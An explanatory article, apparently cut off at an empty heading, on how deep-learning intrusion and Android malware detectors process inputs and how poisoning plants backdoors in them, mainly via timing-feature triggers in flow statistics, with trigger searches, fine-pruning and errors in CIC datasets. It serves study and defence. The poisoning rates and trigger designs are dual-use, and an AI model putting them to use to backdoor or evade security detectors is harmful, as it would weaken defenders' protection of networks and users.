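# Deep-learning detectors for network intrusions and Android malware: how they process inputs and how their training data can be poisoned

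## What these detectors do and how their training can be corrupted

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic on a computer network for signs of attack. An Android malware detector examines an app and estimates whether it is malicious, preferably before anyone installs it. Many detectors of both kinds now use deep learning, in which a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple numerical units, learns from a large set of examples to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. Much of this training data comes from outside the organisation that runs the detector, and some of it comes from the attackers the detector is meant to catch. Inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes is called data poisoning.

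*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents, meaning violations or imminent violations of security policy. An incident can be accidental, as when someone mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. Network-based systems usually sit at a boundary, close to a firewall or a remote-access server. Other systems look for unusual flows inside an organisation's network. A flow is a single record summarising the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection.

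Android malware detectors inspect an APK, the package file in which an app is distributed. A detector can run the app in an isolated environment and record its behaviour (dynamic analysis), or it can read the file without running it (static analysis). *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on static analysis because many commercial products use it to check a file before it runs.

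### From signatures to learned detectors

Older detectors compare new traffic or files with a list of signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) describes signature matching as working well on known attacks but struggling with new ones. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal traffic and flags departures from it, which can catch new attacks but produces more false alarms. A common deep-learning version uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, and treats the error in the reproduction as a measure of how unusual the input is. The other main design is the classifier, which learns from labelled examples of harmless and malicious items.

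An attacker may be able to corrupt a learned detector just by supplying training examples, whereas corrupting a hand-written signature list requires access to the list. This weakness is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that automatically generated signatures for computer worms. That system was vulnerable because it learned from data that attackers could supply.

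### The shared training chain

Network and Android detectors go through the same six steps, and outsiders have some influence at every one of them.

| Step | What the defender does | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records traffic at a sensor, or gathers apps from stores and file-scanning services | Anyone who sends traffic to the network or uploads a file |
| Label | Marks each example harmless or malicious, often with antivirus verdicts | Antivirus companies, and anyone who can make a file that misleads their scanners |
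| Extract features | Turns each example into a fixed list of numbers | The author of the app or the sender of the traffic, who decides what there is to measure |
| Train | Fits the model to the numbers and labels | Suppliers of code or ready-made models; otherwise only those who shaped the data |
| Deploy | Applies the model to new traffic or apps | Attackers, who choose their own inputs and can sometimes observe the verdicts |
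| Retrain | Repeats the chain with newer data | All of the above, who by now may know how the deployed model behaves |

Severi and colleagues estimate that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, which leaves them little choice but to accept files from strangers. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore acquire data from threat-intelligence platforms, where any user can submit a file and a pool of antivirus engines labels it. Screening these files takes specialists and special tools, and there are far too many to check thoroughly. Because the companies tend to train their models in-house, or at least keep control of the training software, an outsider could more plausibly tamper with the data than with the training procedure.

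Labels can be unreliable even without an attacker. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) notes that detectors need reliable labels to learn from, but such labels usually do not exist for malware and network attacks. Researchers fall back on services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus engines that do not always agree.

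Vassilev and colleagues list only a few documented cases of detectors being poisoned outside the laboratory, and consider such attacks hard to mount because they require some control over training. In one case, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Google's Gmail spam filter. In another, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a popular virus-sharing platform, which made VirusTotal's classification of the family less accurate. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), the altered files in the second case did not always run but still received the family's label, so a file that cannot harm anyone can enter a training set as an example of ransomware. These cases show that people do attempt poisoning, but they are too few to show how often, and most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments.

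### Feature space and problem space

The neural network in these detectors takes a feature vector as input. This is a fixed-length list of numbers that a program called the feature extractor computes from the packets or the app file. In network detectors, the numbers can describe packet headers, flows or raw content. In Android detectors, they record details such as the permissions an app requests.

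*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) represents the feature extractor as a function φ: Z → X, where Z is the problem space of real packets and apps, and X is the feature space of vectors of *n* numbers. For an object *z*, the model receives only the vector *x* = φ(*z*).

Suppose an extractor describes a connection by its number of packets, total bytes and mean bytes per packet. A connection of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes becomes (10, 5000, 500). Ten equal packets produce that vector, and so do one large packet and nine small ones with the same total, so nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the vector. No traffic produces the vector (10, 5000, 900), because 5,000 divided by 10 is not 900. To get a mean of 900 with ten packets, a sender has to send 9,000 bytes, which also changes the total. Pierazzi and colleagues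 call such unintended changes side-effect features. A change to a feature vector is realisable if some working app or valid traffic would produce the resulting vector.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on an attack in the problem space. The attacker must be able to make the change, the malware must still work afterwards, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Much research has skipped these conditions. Of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning in the six years before their paper, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those stayed in feature space. Such experiments can show that a model would misclassify a certain vector, but not whether anyone could build an app that produces it. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, however, Pierazzi and colleagues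 automatically generated working evasive malware in a few minutes per app on average.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

That last experiment was an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input at deployment so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning happens during training, and Vassilev and colleagues classify it by the attacker's goal.

Availability poisoning makes the model less accurate on all kinds of inputs, until it is of little use. In an early experiment, researchers filled spam with words typical of legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail too. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs, such as a particular file. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misclassify inputs that contain a chosen pattern of feature values, called the trigger. The idea came from image recognition.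 In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attackers' chosen class.

In clean-label poisoning the inserted examples carry their correct labels, because the attacker has no control over labelling. This is a restriction on the attacker's means, and it can apply to any of the three goals. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they fit malware detection well, since the labels there come from antivirus engines that the attacker does not run. (The fit is imperfect. Some attackers can provoke a wrong label by altering a file, a practice known as label spoofing.)

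A backdoor can be stated exactly. Let *F* be the model trained on clean data and *F*_b the poisoned one. Following Severi and colleagues, an ideal backdoor satisfies

*F*_b(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary input *x*,

*F*(*x*_t) = *y* but *F*_b(*x*_t) = *y*_t ≠ *y* for every input *x*_t that carries the trigger,

where *y* is the correct class and *y*_t the class the attacker wants. With 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious, the malware author wants *F*_b(*x*_t) = 0 where the clean model would have answered 1. Real backdoors meet both conditions only approximately.

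A good backdoor is hard for a defender to notice because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so test scores stay the same. Availability poisoning lowers those scores, so routine monitoring usually reveals it.

Poisoning can work even when every label is correct, because training favours any pattern that helps predict the labels. If a normally rare combination of feature values appears repeatedly in harmless training files and almost never in malware, the model learns to treat it as evidence that a file is harmless. Severi and colleagues describe the effect geometrically. The poisoned examples form a dense patch in the feature space, and the boundary between the two classes shifts to accommodate it. Nearby clean examples counteract this shift, but the patch outweighs them if it is dense enough, if its neighbourhood is sparse, or if the model had little confidence there to begin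 with.

The attacker also has to put the trigger into the malware later. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both training and test data. Malware writers already have the necessary control over test data because they write the samples that the detector will examine.

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in security experiments commonly includes which features the extractor computes. White-box results describe the worst case for the defender and do not predict what a typical criminal could do.

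### How SHAP scores features

Several attacks begin by finding out which features most affect a model's decisions, usually with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to explain single predictions. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the features of one input one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the change can depend on which features were added earlier, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature *i* is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]), its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a model gives weight 2 to a request for permission to send text messages, which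 20% of apps make, and weight −1 to an advertising library, which 50% contain. For an app with both, the permission contributes 2 × (1 − 0.2) = +1.6 and the library contributes −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5, so the app's score is 1.1 above average. In a malware classifier, a positive contribution pushes the prediction towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless".

The scores can be computed for any type of model, which attracted Severi and colleagues. Summed over a dataset, they indicate where a model has strong evidence for one class and where it has hardly any for either. Arp and colleagues recommend that defenders use explanation methods to check whether a detector has learned signs of malice or some accident of the dataset. Exact scores take a lot of computation, however, and the usual approximations treat features as independent. Packet count, byte count and mean packet size are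 not independent, so an approximation may score the model on vectors that no traffic could produce.

### Concept drift and retraining

A detector also goes out of date without being poisoned. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of Android and other malware detectors, uses "concept drift", as is common in security, to mean any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. In virtual drift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, for example, when harmless apps adopt a new programming library. In real drift, that relation changes, for example, when feature values that used to indicate a harmless app start to appear in malware.

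Malware drifts persistently because its developers respond to the detectors. *Trident* (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders patch software and update their detectors, and attackers then modify their methods. It also cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their work to public scanning tools. The drift may be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. A rising error rate would reveal it, but computing an error rate requires true labels, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that these arrive late in malware detection. Defenders therefore often use a drift detector that flags inputs unlike the training data.

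The model eventually needs new data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies: never retrain, retrain at fixed intervals, or retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm, which saves computation. The main remedy is active learning, in which experts label a few selected new samples and the defender retrains the model on them. *Trident* rates this effective but slow and costly, because expert time is scarce. The model can also be retrained without experts on pseudo-labels, which it assigns itself, but it then risks learning its own mistakes.

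Each round of retraining gives attackers another chance to poison a detector's training data. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collected, attackers created poisoned samples after the first model was in service and relied on continual updates to add them to the training data. The researchers also describe a similar attack on industrial plants, whose detectors need regular retraining because sensor readings drift. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept the readings of a later attack as normal. A defender can avoid this risk by never retraining, but the detector then becomes outdated as malware changes.

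Drift can also distort experimental results. Shuffling old and new samples together before splitting them into training and test sets inflates a model's score, because the model trains on samples newer than some of those it is tested on. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% had, at least in part, this problem or a related one in which the model benefits from information it would not have in practice.

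### What the scores mean

Four counts describe a detector's performance on a test set: true positives (malicious items it flags), false positives (harmless items it flags), false negatives (malicious items it misses) and true negatives (harmless items it passes). From these come

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of alarms that are real;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of malicious items caught;
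- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only if both are high.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar measure but is close to useless in this field. Suppose a network carries 1 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 100 of the 1,100 alarms an analyst faces are real, a precision of 9%. Recall is 100%, but F1 is only 0.17. Accuracy is 99.9%, which is lower than the 99.99% that a detector would reach by never raising an alarm.

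In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument with a small installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them due to intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms were real. For two thirds to be real, the rate had to fall to 1 in 100,000 and the detector had to catch every intrusion. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a system that was so often wrong. In the example above, a poisoning attack that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms a day but lower accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.0%.

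Accuracy can mislead in the same way for Android apps. Arp and colleagues tested a classifier that used the features of DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, on two datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's Play store. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in the first dataset and from the Play store in the second. Accuracy fell only slightly from the first to the second, from 99.4% to 98.0%, while recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The Play store's web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to identify which store an app came from.

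Poisoning experiments also report the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied or altered, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants. The attack success rate means little without a clean model's error rate for comparison. The classifier that Arp and colleagues trained on Play-store apps alone missed about 15% of malware with no attacker involved, so an attack success rate of 15% against it would be no evidence of a backdoor. A fair test also runs the same triggered inputs through a clean model and counts as backdoor successes only the errors that the clean model does not make.

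## How packets become flow statistics, and a backdoor in one timing feature

Network detectors differ in how much of the traffic reaches the model. Some reduce each flow to a few dozen statistics. Others give the model the packets' raw bytes, or a list of their sizes and times. A growing number feed the packets to a large model pretrained on other traffic.

### Flow statistics

An extractor first groups packets into flows. CICFlowMeter, an extractor from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC), groups packets that share five values: the two addresses, the two ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and the transport protocol. Each flow includes both directions of a conversation. Packets travelling in the same direction as the first one are forward packets, and the replies are backward packets. According to *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer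 and Joosen, 2021), the tool closes a flow when the connection ends or a time limit runs out, and then computes about 80 features. Many are statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation) of packet sizes and of the time gaps between packets, called inter-arrival times.

Suppose a client sends four packets, at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 seconds, and receives none. If the client delays the last packet until 5.0 seconds, the features change as follows.

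| Feature | Last packet at 2.0 s | Last packet at 5.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 4 | 4 |
| Duration | 2.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Shortest gap | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Longest gap | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Mean gap | 0.67 s | 1.67 s |
| Packets per second | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The sender's one change altered four of these features. These are the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described. Changing the duration to 5.0 seconds but leaving the longest gap at 1.5 seconds would not be realisable, because three gaps of at most 1.5 seconds add up to at most 4.5 seconds.

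A sender also controls only part of the vector. The client in the example decides when the forward packets leave, though the network may delay them. The timing of the backward packets depends mostly on the machine at the other end, which belongs to the victim in a password-guessing attack. The attacker may control both machines in botnet traffic, where an infected computer contacts its controller.

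### Packet bytes and packet sequences

A packet sequence lists each packet's size, direction and time since the previous packet, so it preserves the order of events that flow statistics discard. CESNET-QUIC22, a dataset from a national research network, stores the first thirty packets of every flow this way.

Other extractors read raw bytes. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of classifiers for encrypted traffic, describe the usual ways to cut traffic to a fixed length. One design takes the first *m* bytes of each of the first *n* packets, so 128 bytes from each of five packets give the model 640 numbers. Another treats the whole flow as one stream and keeps only the beginning, very often 784 bytes. Extractors pad shorter inputs. The delay in the example above would barely change such an input, because packet bytes mostly do not record arrival times.

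Packet headers carry addresses, ports and counters, which can identify a particular machine or connection. The rest of each packet is the payload, which is now mostly encrypted. With TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, a model can learn nothing from an encrypted payload except its length. Some earlier results seemed to support the assumption that a model could learn more, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most of the proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had used unencrypted traffic, because they relied on old datasets.

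### Pretrained traffic encoders

In pretraining, a method borrowed from language models, developers hide parts of the input and train a network to fill them in, which requires no labels. The resulting encoder turns traffic into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller classifier then learns from labelled embeddings. ET-BERT applies this method to packet bytes. YaTC and NetMamba convert the first five packets of a flow into something like a small image, while netFound also takes in timing and the total bytes transferred (*Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, 2025). *NetVAD* (2026) uses netFound as the encoder for an intrusion detector that trains only on benign traffic. Most tests of these encoders, however, have been on recognizing apps or websites.

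Published scores are often above 95%, but they depend heavily on how researchers divided the data. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) retested five published encoders on tasks that included identifying which of 120 websites a packet belonged to. ET-BERT reached 97.4% accuracy when they assigned packets to the training and test sets at random, but only 28.0% when they kept all packets of a flow in the same set. The random split put packets from the same connection in both sets. Such packets have similar sequence numbers, which are counters that start from a random value in each connection, so the model could match a test packet to a connection in the training set and repeat its label.

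Pretraining contributed almost nothing to the high score. Zhao and colleagues replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones, trained the model on the same random split, and got 97.1%. Under the stricter split, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) matched or beat all five encoders using hand-picked header fields that excluded addresses.

They also tested the sequence-number explanation by randomising those numbers and the packets' timestamps. Accuracy fell to 19.5% when they randomised only the test set, and to 52.2% when they randomised the training set too. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, explain why such figures differ. Changing only the test data removes information but also gives the model inputs unlike any it trained on, so the drop exaggerates how much the model needed that information. When they blanked out addresses only in the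 test set, YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points. Blanking them out in the training data too eliminated nearly all of that loss.

Keeping flows whole is still a fairly lenient test, because one computer may open hundreds of similar flows. Yu and colleagues also split the data by the machine that opened each connection. On ISCXVPN, a dataset of ordinary and VPN traffic, YaTC's macro-F1 (its F1 score averaged over all classes) fell from 0.78 to 0.23, and NetMamba's fell from 0.73 to 0.24. On USTC-TFC, which includes malware traffic, both fell from about 0.99 to 0.75. A simple linear classifier scored 0.74 there, about 0.01 below the two encoders.

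No single way of splitting data into training and test sets suits every dataset. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) compared several splits on two datasets, using their own neural classifier, which works on packet sizes, directions and times. In the first dataset, every recording contained a single app. Keeping each recording entirely in either the training or the test set lowered macro-F1 from 0.992 to 0.567, partly because some apps then appeared only in the test set. In CESNET-QUIC22, separating the recording days or the clients made no measurable difference, but separating the servers lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.59. Before any training, they recommend checking how well a small decision tree can predict the labels from one identifier, such as the server address, and choosing a split under which the tree fails.

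Some gains remain when the data is split by flow, so that each flow falls entirely in the training set or the test set. Zhao and colleagues found that netFound, after full retraining, identified the right website for 90.8% of whole flows under such a split. *NetCoFi* (2026), which introduces a newer model, reports macro-F1 gains of 3.3 points for packets and 4.6 for flows, also with flow-level splits. These gains are much smaller than those reported in older papers, and a flow-level split can still put the same client in both sets.

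The encoders appear to do best on the task closest to intrusion detection, which is telling malware traffic from harmless traffic. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the USTC-TFC dataset, all five did this with at least 97.6% accuracy, even with flows kept whole and the encoders left unchanged. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators generated the harmless traffic with a simulation appliance and took the malware traffic from real networks. A model could therefore score well by recognising where the traffic came from, much as the DREBIN classifier partly learned to recognise app stores.

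### A backdoor in the timing features

Flow statistics remain a common input, and researchers can poison them by editing a table. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, did this with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic and attacks. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers to sort flows into benign traffic and several types of attack. They altered between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data so that a chosen value in one feature would make the model classify attacks as benign. Their tests covered botnet traffic, password guessing ("brute force"), and denial-of-service attacks from one source (DoS) or many (DDoS).

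Spelter and colleagues report that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough for an effective backdoor. *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) puts the dataset at 16,232,943 flows, and they trained on 80% of the data, so 0.001% is about 130 flows. This is an estimate because they also removed invalid records. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) reports that a different extractor produced 18,893,708 flows from the same recordings, which would raise the estimate to about 150. One computer could open that many connections in a short time, but getting them into somebody's training set with useful labels would be harder.

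The amount of poisoned data the backdoor needed depended on the trigger feature and the attack type. Averaged over the four attack types, the backdoor worked almost every time at very low poisoning rates when the trigger was in a timing feature, such as the longest gap between packets in the flow or the total of the gaps between backward packets. Triggers in packets per second needed much more poisoned data. In one series of tests on brute-force traffic, the attack success rate was only 28% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, or about 650 flows. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in the tests with two poisoned features.

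Spelter and colleagues attribute the advantage of timing features to what those features mean, but they did not test a mechanism. Differences in scale could plausibly explain it. Packets per second is a count divided by a duration, so very short flows can produce enormous values. Two packets a millionth of a second apart give a rate of 2 million. On a scale that has to accommodate such values, most flows are close to zero, and the difference between 2.0 and 0.8 packets per second is negligible. The flow's time limit keeps durations and gaps between packets within a narrower range, where an unusual value remains distinct. A few poisoned flows can then form the kind of dense, isolated patch that Severi and colleagues described.

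The model may also have relied on timing to begin with. Spelter and colleagues took a detector whose backdoor used the backward packet rate and measured how far they had to shift each feature before at least 80% of attacks passed as benign. The four features that needed the smallest shifts all described gaps between packets. If small changes in timing can already change the model's classification, the model has less to learn for a timing backdoor to work.

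Poisoning two features together strengthened the backdoor. The forward packet rate and the total packet rate each worked poorly alone, but poisoning both brought the attack's success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates. Poisoning the flow's duration and the total time between its forward packets raised the success rate to 100% for botnet and DDoS traffic at a poisoning rate of 0.005%.

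Both pairs raise the question of whether the changes are realisable. The total packet rate is the sum of the forward and backward rates, so the forward rate can never exceed it. The forward gaps add up to the time between the first and last forward packets, which can never exceed the duration. An editor who changes these numbers separately can create combinations that stand out to the model precisely because no traffic produces them. Spelter and colleagues changed feature values, not packets, and did not test whether anyone could send traffic with the triggers they used. (Other researchers have built triggers in real traffic. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), for example, makes them out of raw packets.)

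Spelter and colleagues also do not say whether they altered the labels of the poisoned flows. Their published figures could therefore come from a clean-label attack, which might require only sending harmless traffic, or from one that also requires influence over labelling. The researchers acknowledge that their results come from one dataset and one family of models.

### Looking for the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor does not know which of the 80 features to examine, so Spelter and colleagues propose testing them one at a time. Their method takes inputs that the model classifies as attacks, changes one feature in all of them, and records the smallest change that gets most of them classified as benign. It tries adding a constant to the feature's value, replacing the value with a constant, and replacing it with values drawn from benign flows.

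This search alone is not enough, because some features easily sway clean detectors too. In the detector with the poisoned backward packet rate, that feature ranked only 21st by the size of the change required. The researchers therefore built a clean baseline by distillation, in which a second model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a first. The baseline had the same design as the suspect model but learned from a small set of trusted data with no trigger, so it should have picked up the normal behaviour without the backdoor.

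The defender runs the same search on both models and gives each feature a score:

score = (*D* + *A* + √(*D*² + *A*²)) / 3

*D* is the difference between the two models in the smallest change required, and *A* is the difference in the highest attack success rate. The method divides each by the largest difference for any feature, so both lie between 0 and 1. When the flow's duration carried the trigger, *D* was 1 and *A* was 0.88, so its score was (1 + 0.88 + 1.33) / 3 = 1.07, clearly above the next feature's 0.67. The backward packet rate, which had ranked 21st in the simple search, also ranked first by this score when it was the poisoned feature.

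The search was less accurate when the trigger was in the total of the backward gaps. It ranked that feature second, with a score of 0.889, behind the backward packet rate at 0.914. Both features depend on when the replies arrive, which could explain the error. An analyst who checked the top few candidates would still have found the trigger, but an automatic repair that acted only on the first would have targeted the wrong feature. Triggers spread over several features are harder still to find with a search that changes one feature at a time, and the published rankings cover only single-feature backdoors.

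The method also needs trusted data. A small set is enough, but it must be known to be clean and include enough ordinary variety for the baseline to behave like a normal detector. Without that variety, the comparison will flag harmless differences between the two models.

### Why pruning worked in one study and failed in another

Once defenders know the trigger, they can delete the training examples that contain it and train a new model. If they no longer have the training data, they can try fine-pruning, which removes neurons linked to the backdoor and briefly retrains the network on clean data. Spelter and colleagues did this for the brute-force backdoor. The flow counts below assume the training set of about 13 million flows.

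| Poisoning rate | Approximate flows | Success before | Success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

The exception is at 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor had worked every time, where about a quarter of the triggered attacks still got through. Oddly, a backdoor made with 650 flows survives when one made with 6,500 does not, and the cause is unclear.

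Seven years earlier, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019). They imagined a customer buying a trained detector from a vendor that may have hidden a backdoor in it. Their detector also had five layers, and they trained versions of it on CIC-IDS-2017, the predecessor of Spelter and colleagues' dataset, and on UNSW-NB15, from an Australian university. The trigger was a slight variation in "time to live", a counter in each packet's header that stops lost packets from circulating forever. This counter normally stays the same throughout a flow, and it varied in only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in CIC-IDS-2017 and 7 of more than 2 million in UNSW-NB15. A sender can set the counter, so this trigger could appear in real traffic, unlike an edited table entry. The backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the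 time.

Bachl and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with defences developed for image recognition. Pruning relies on some neurons responding only to the trigger and so staying inactive on clean data, which would let a defender find and remove them without knowing the trigger. Retraining on clean data is supposed to overwrite whatever remains of the backdoor in the other neurons. On the intrusion detectors, pruning did not remove the backdoor at all and eventually damaged normal detection. Retraining weakened the backdoor so slowly that training a new model from scratch would have taken less computation. Combining the two generally failed as well.

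Bachl and colleagues looked into why pruning mostly failed. If a network had separate backdoor neurons, each neuron's activity would track the trigger either closely or not at all. Most neurons fell somewhere in between, so they were apparently used for both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Only pruning the first layer alone and then retraining partly worked, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. Bachl and colleagues suspected this worked because their trigger was so simple, and doubted it would work in general.

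The two studies used different data, networks and triggers, so nobody can say for certain why the results diverged. The most important difference is probably what the defender knew. Bachl and colleagues removed neurons that were quiet on clean data. Spelter and colleagues compared the network's responses with and without the identified trigger, removed the neurons that differed most, and kept measuring the attack success rate to decide when to stop. A defender who has not found the trigger can do neither. Their success therefore depends on the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong neurons. (Repairing malware classifiers, a later subject, involves similar difficulties.)

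Bachl and colleagues had more success detecting the backdoor. They set one feature to the same value in every flow, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for a range of values to draw a curve. The curve for variation in time to live should have been nearly flat, but it dropped sharply towards "benign" at certain small values. An expert would find that suspicious even without a clean model for comparison. The researchers also found with this technique that the detectors depended on the average time to live, because attack and normal traffic happened to have different values in both datasets, not because an attacker had arranged it.

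### Errors in the CIC datasets

That accident is one of many problems in the data these experiments use. Engelen and colleagues examined CIC-IDS-2017 by hand and traced several of its errors to CICFlowMeter. Under TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection ends only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN and put the few packets that followed into a new flow with the same label. These extra flows, which Engelen and colleagues call TCP appendices, made up 25.9% of the dataset.

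The error distorts the kind of timing feature that Spelter and colleagues used for their backdoor. If the packet at 0.5 seconds in the earlier example were a FIN, the tool would record a 0.5-second flow with a longest gap of 0.4 seconds. The packet at 2.0 seconds would become a separate flow with zero duration, so calculating its packet rate would require dividing by zero.

The labels were also unreliable. The dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time, so anything between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as malicious, including failed connections that carried no data. After Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and set aside these failed connections, only 738 of 1,956 botnet flows and 27 of 652 flows from one type of web attack remained. A random forest trained on the original data had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by its refused connections.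 The F1 score for botnets rose from 0.60 on the original data to 0.99 on the corrected data, but overall accuracy was 99% on both.

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 inherited some of these faults, and Engelen and colleagues found errors in its flow construction as well. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented mistakes in how the creators of both datasets staged the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. They also released a corrected version. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that in the 2018 data, the traffic for one brute-force attack and one DoS attack consists only of requests to open a connection and resets that refuse or abort it. This matters for the backdoor results because such a flow contains no password guess, so a trigger that makes it look benign has not hidden a working attack. This traffic may also be why Spelter and colleagues' clean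 model tended to confuse brute-force flows with DoS flows.

These flaws do not fully account for the backdoors, since Bachl and colleagues' trigger worked just as well on UNSW-NB15, which a different institution produced. But they make it hard to apply the 0.001% figure to a real network. Simulated attacks often come from one tool with one configuration, so their flows closely resemble each other. A model that learns a trigger from 130 of them may need to generalise very little to apply it to the rest. Spelter and colleagues also split their data at random within each class, so near-copies of the training flows probably ended up in the test set. A more demanding experiment would delay actual packets, process them with a corrected extractor, and test the model on attacks from a separate recording.

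## Triggers made of real network connections

Spelter and colleagues planted their backdoors by editing a table of flow statistics. An attacker who can only send traffic cannot edit that table, so every trigger value has to come from packets that some machine sent and the extractor measured. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a backdoor still works under this restriction. The attacker in that paper controls one or a few machines on the monitored network, cannot control the labels, and can influence the training data only by opening extra connections.

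### From connection logs to 30-second windows

The detectors in these tests get their input from Zeek, a widely used program that monitors a network and writes one log entry per connection. The manual page on Zeek's *conn.log* explains a real entry for a visit to a web page, which took 0.25 seconds. The machine that opened the connection sent 6 packets containing 77 bytes of data, the web server returned 4 packets containing 295 bytes, and both sides closed the connection normally. The entry records which machines communicated, when, for how long and by which protocol, but not the page requested.

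A sender might not guess how Zeek calculates some of these numbers. Once one side has closed the connection, Zeek excludes trailing packets that carry no new data from the duration, so a late final acknowledgement does not make the connection look longer. For TCP, Zeek calculates the bytes sent from sequence numbers, and the result can be inaccurate for large connections.

The model receives statistics about groups of log entries, not single entries. A second program cuts the log into 30-second windows and groups the entries in each window by internal address and destination port. For each group, it counts connections by protocol and by how they ended, counts the distinct external addresses, and takes the sum, minimum and maximum of packets, bytes and duration. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a later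 paper on defences, reports a total of 1,152 features. The total is presumably that high because the same statistics are repeated for many ports.

### What an added connection can change

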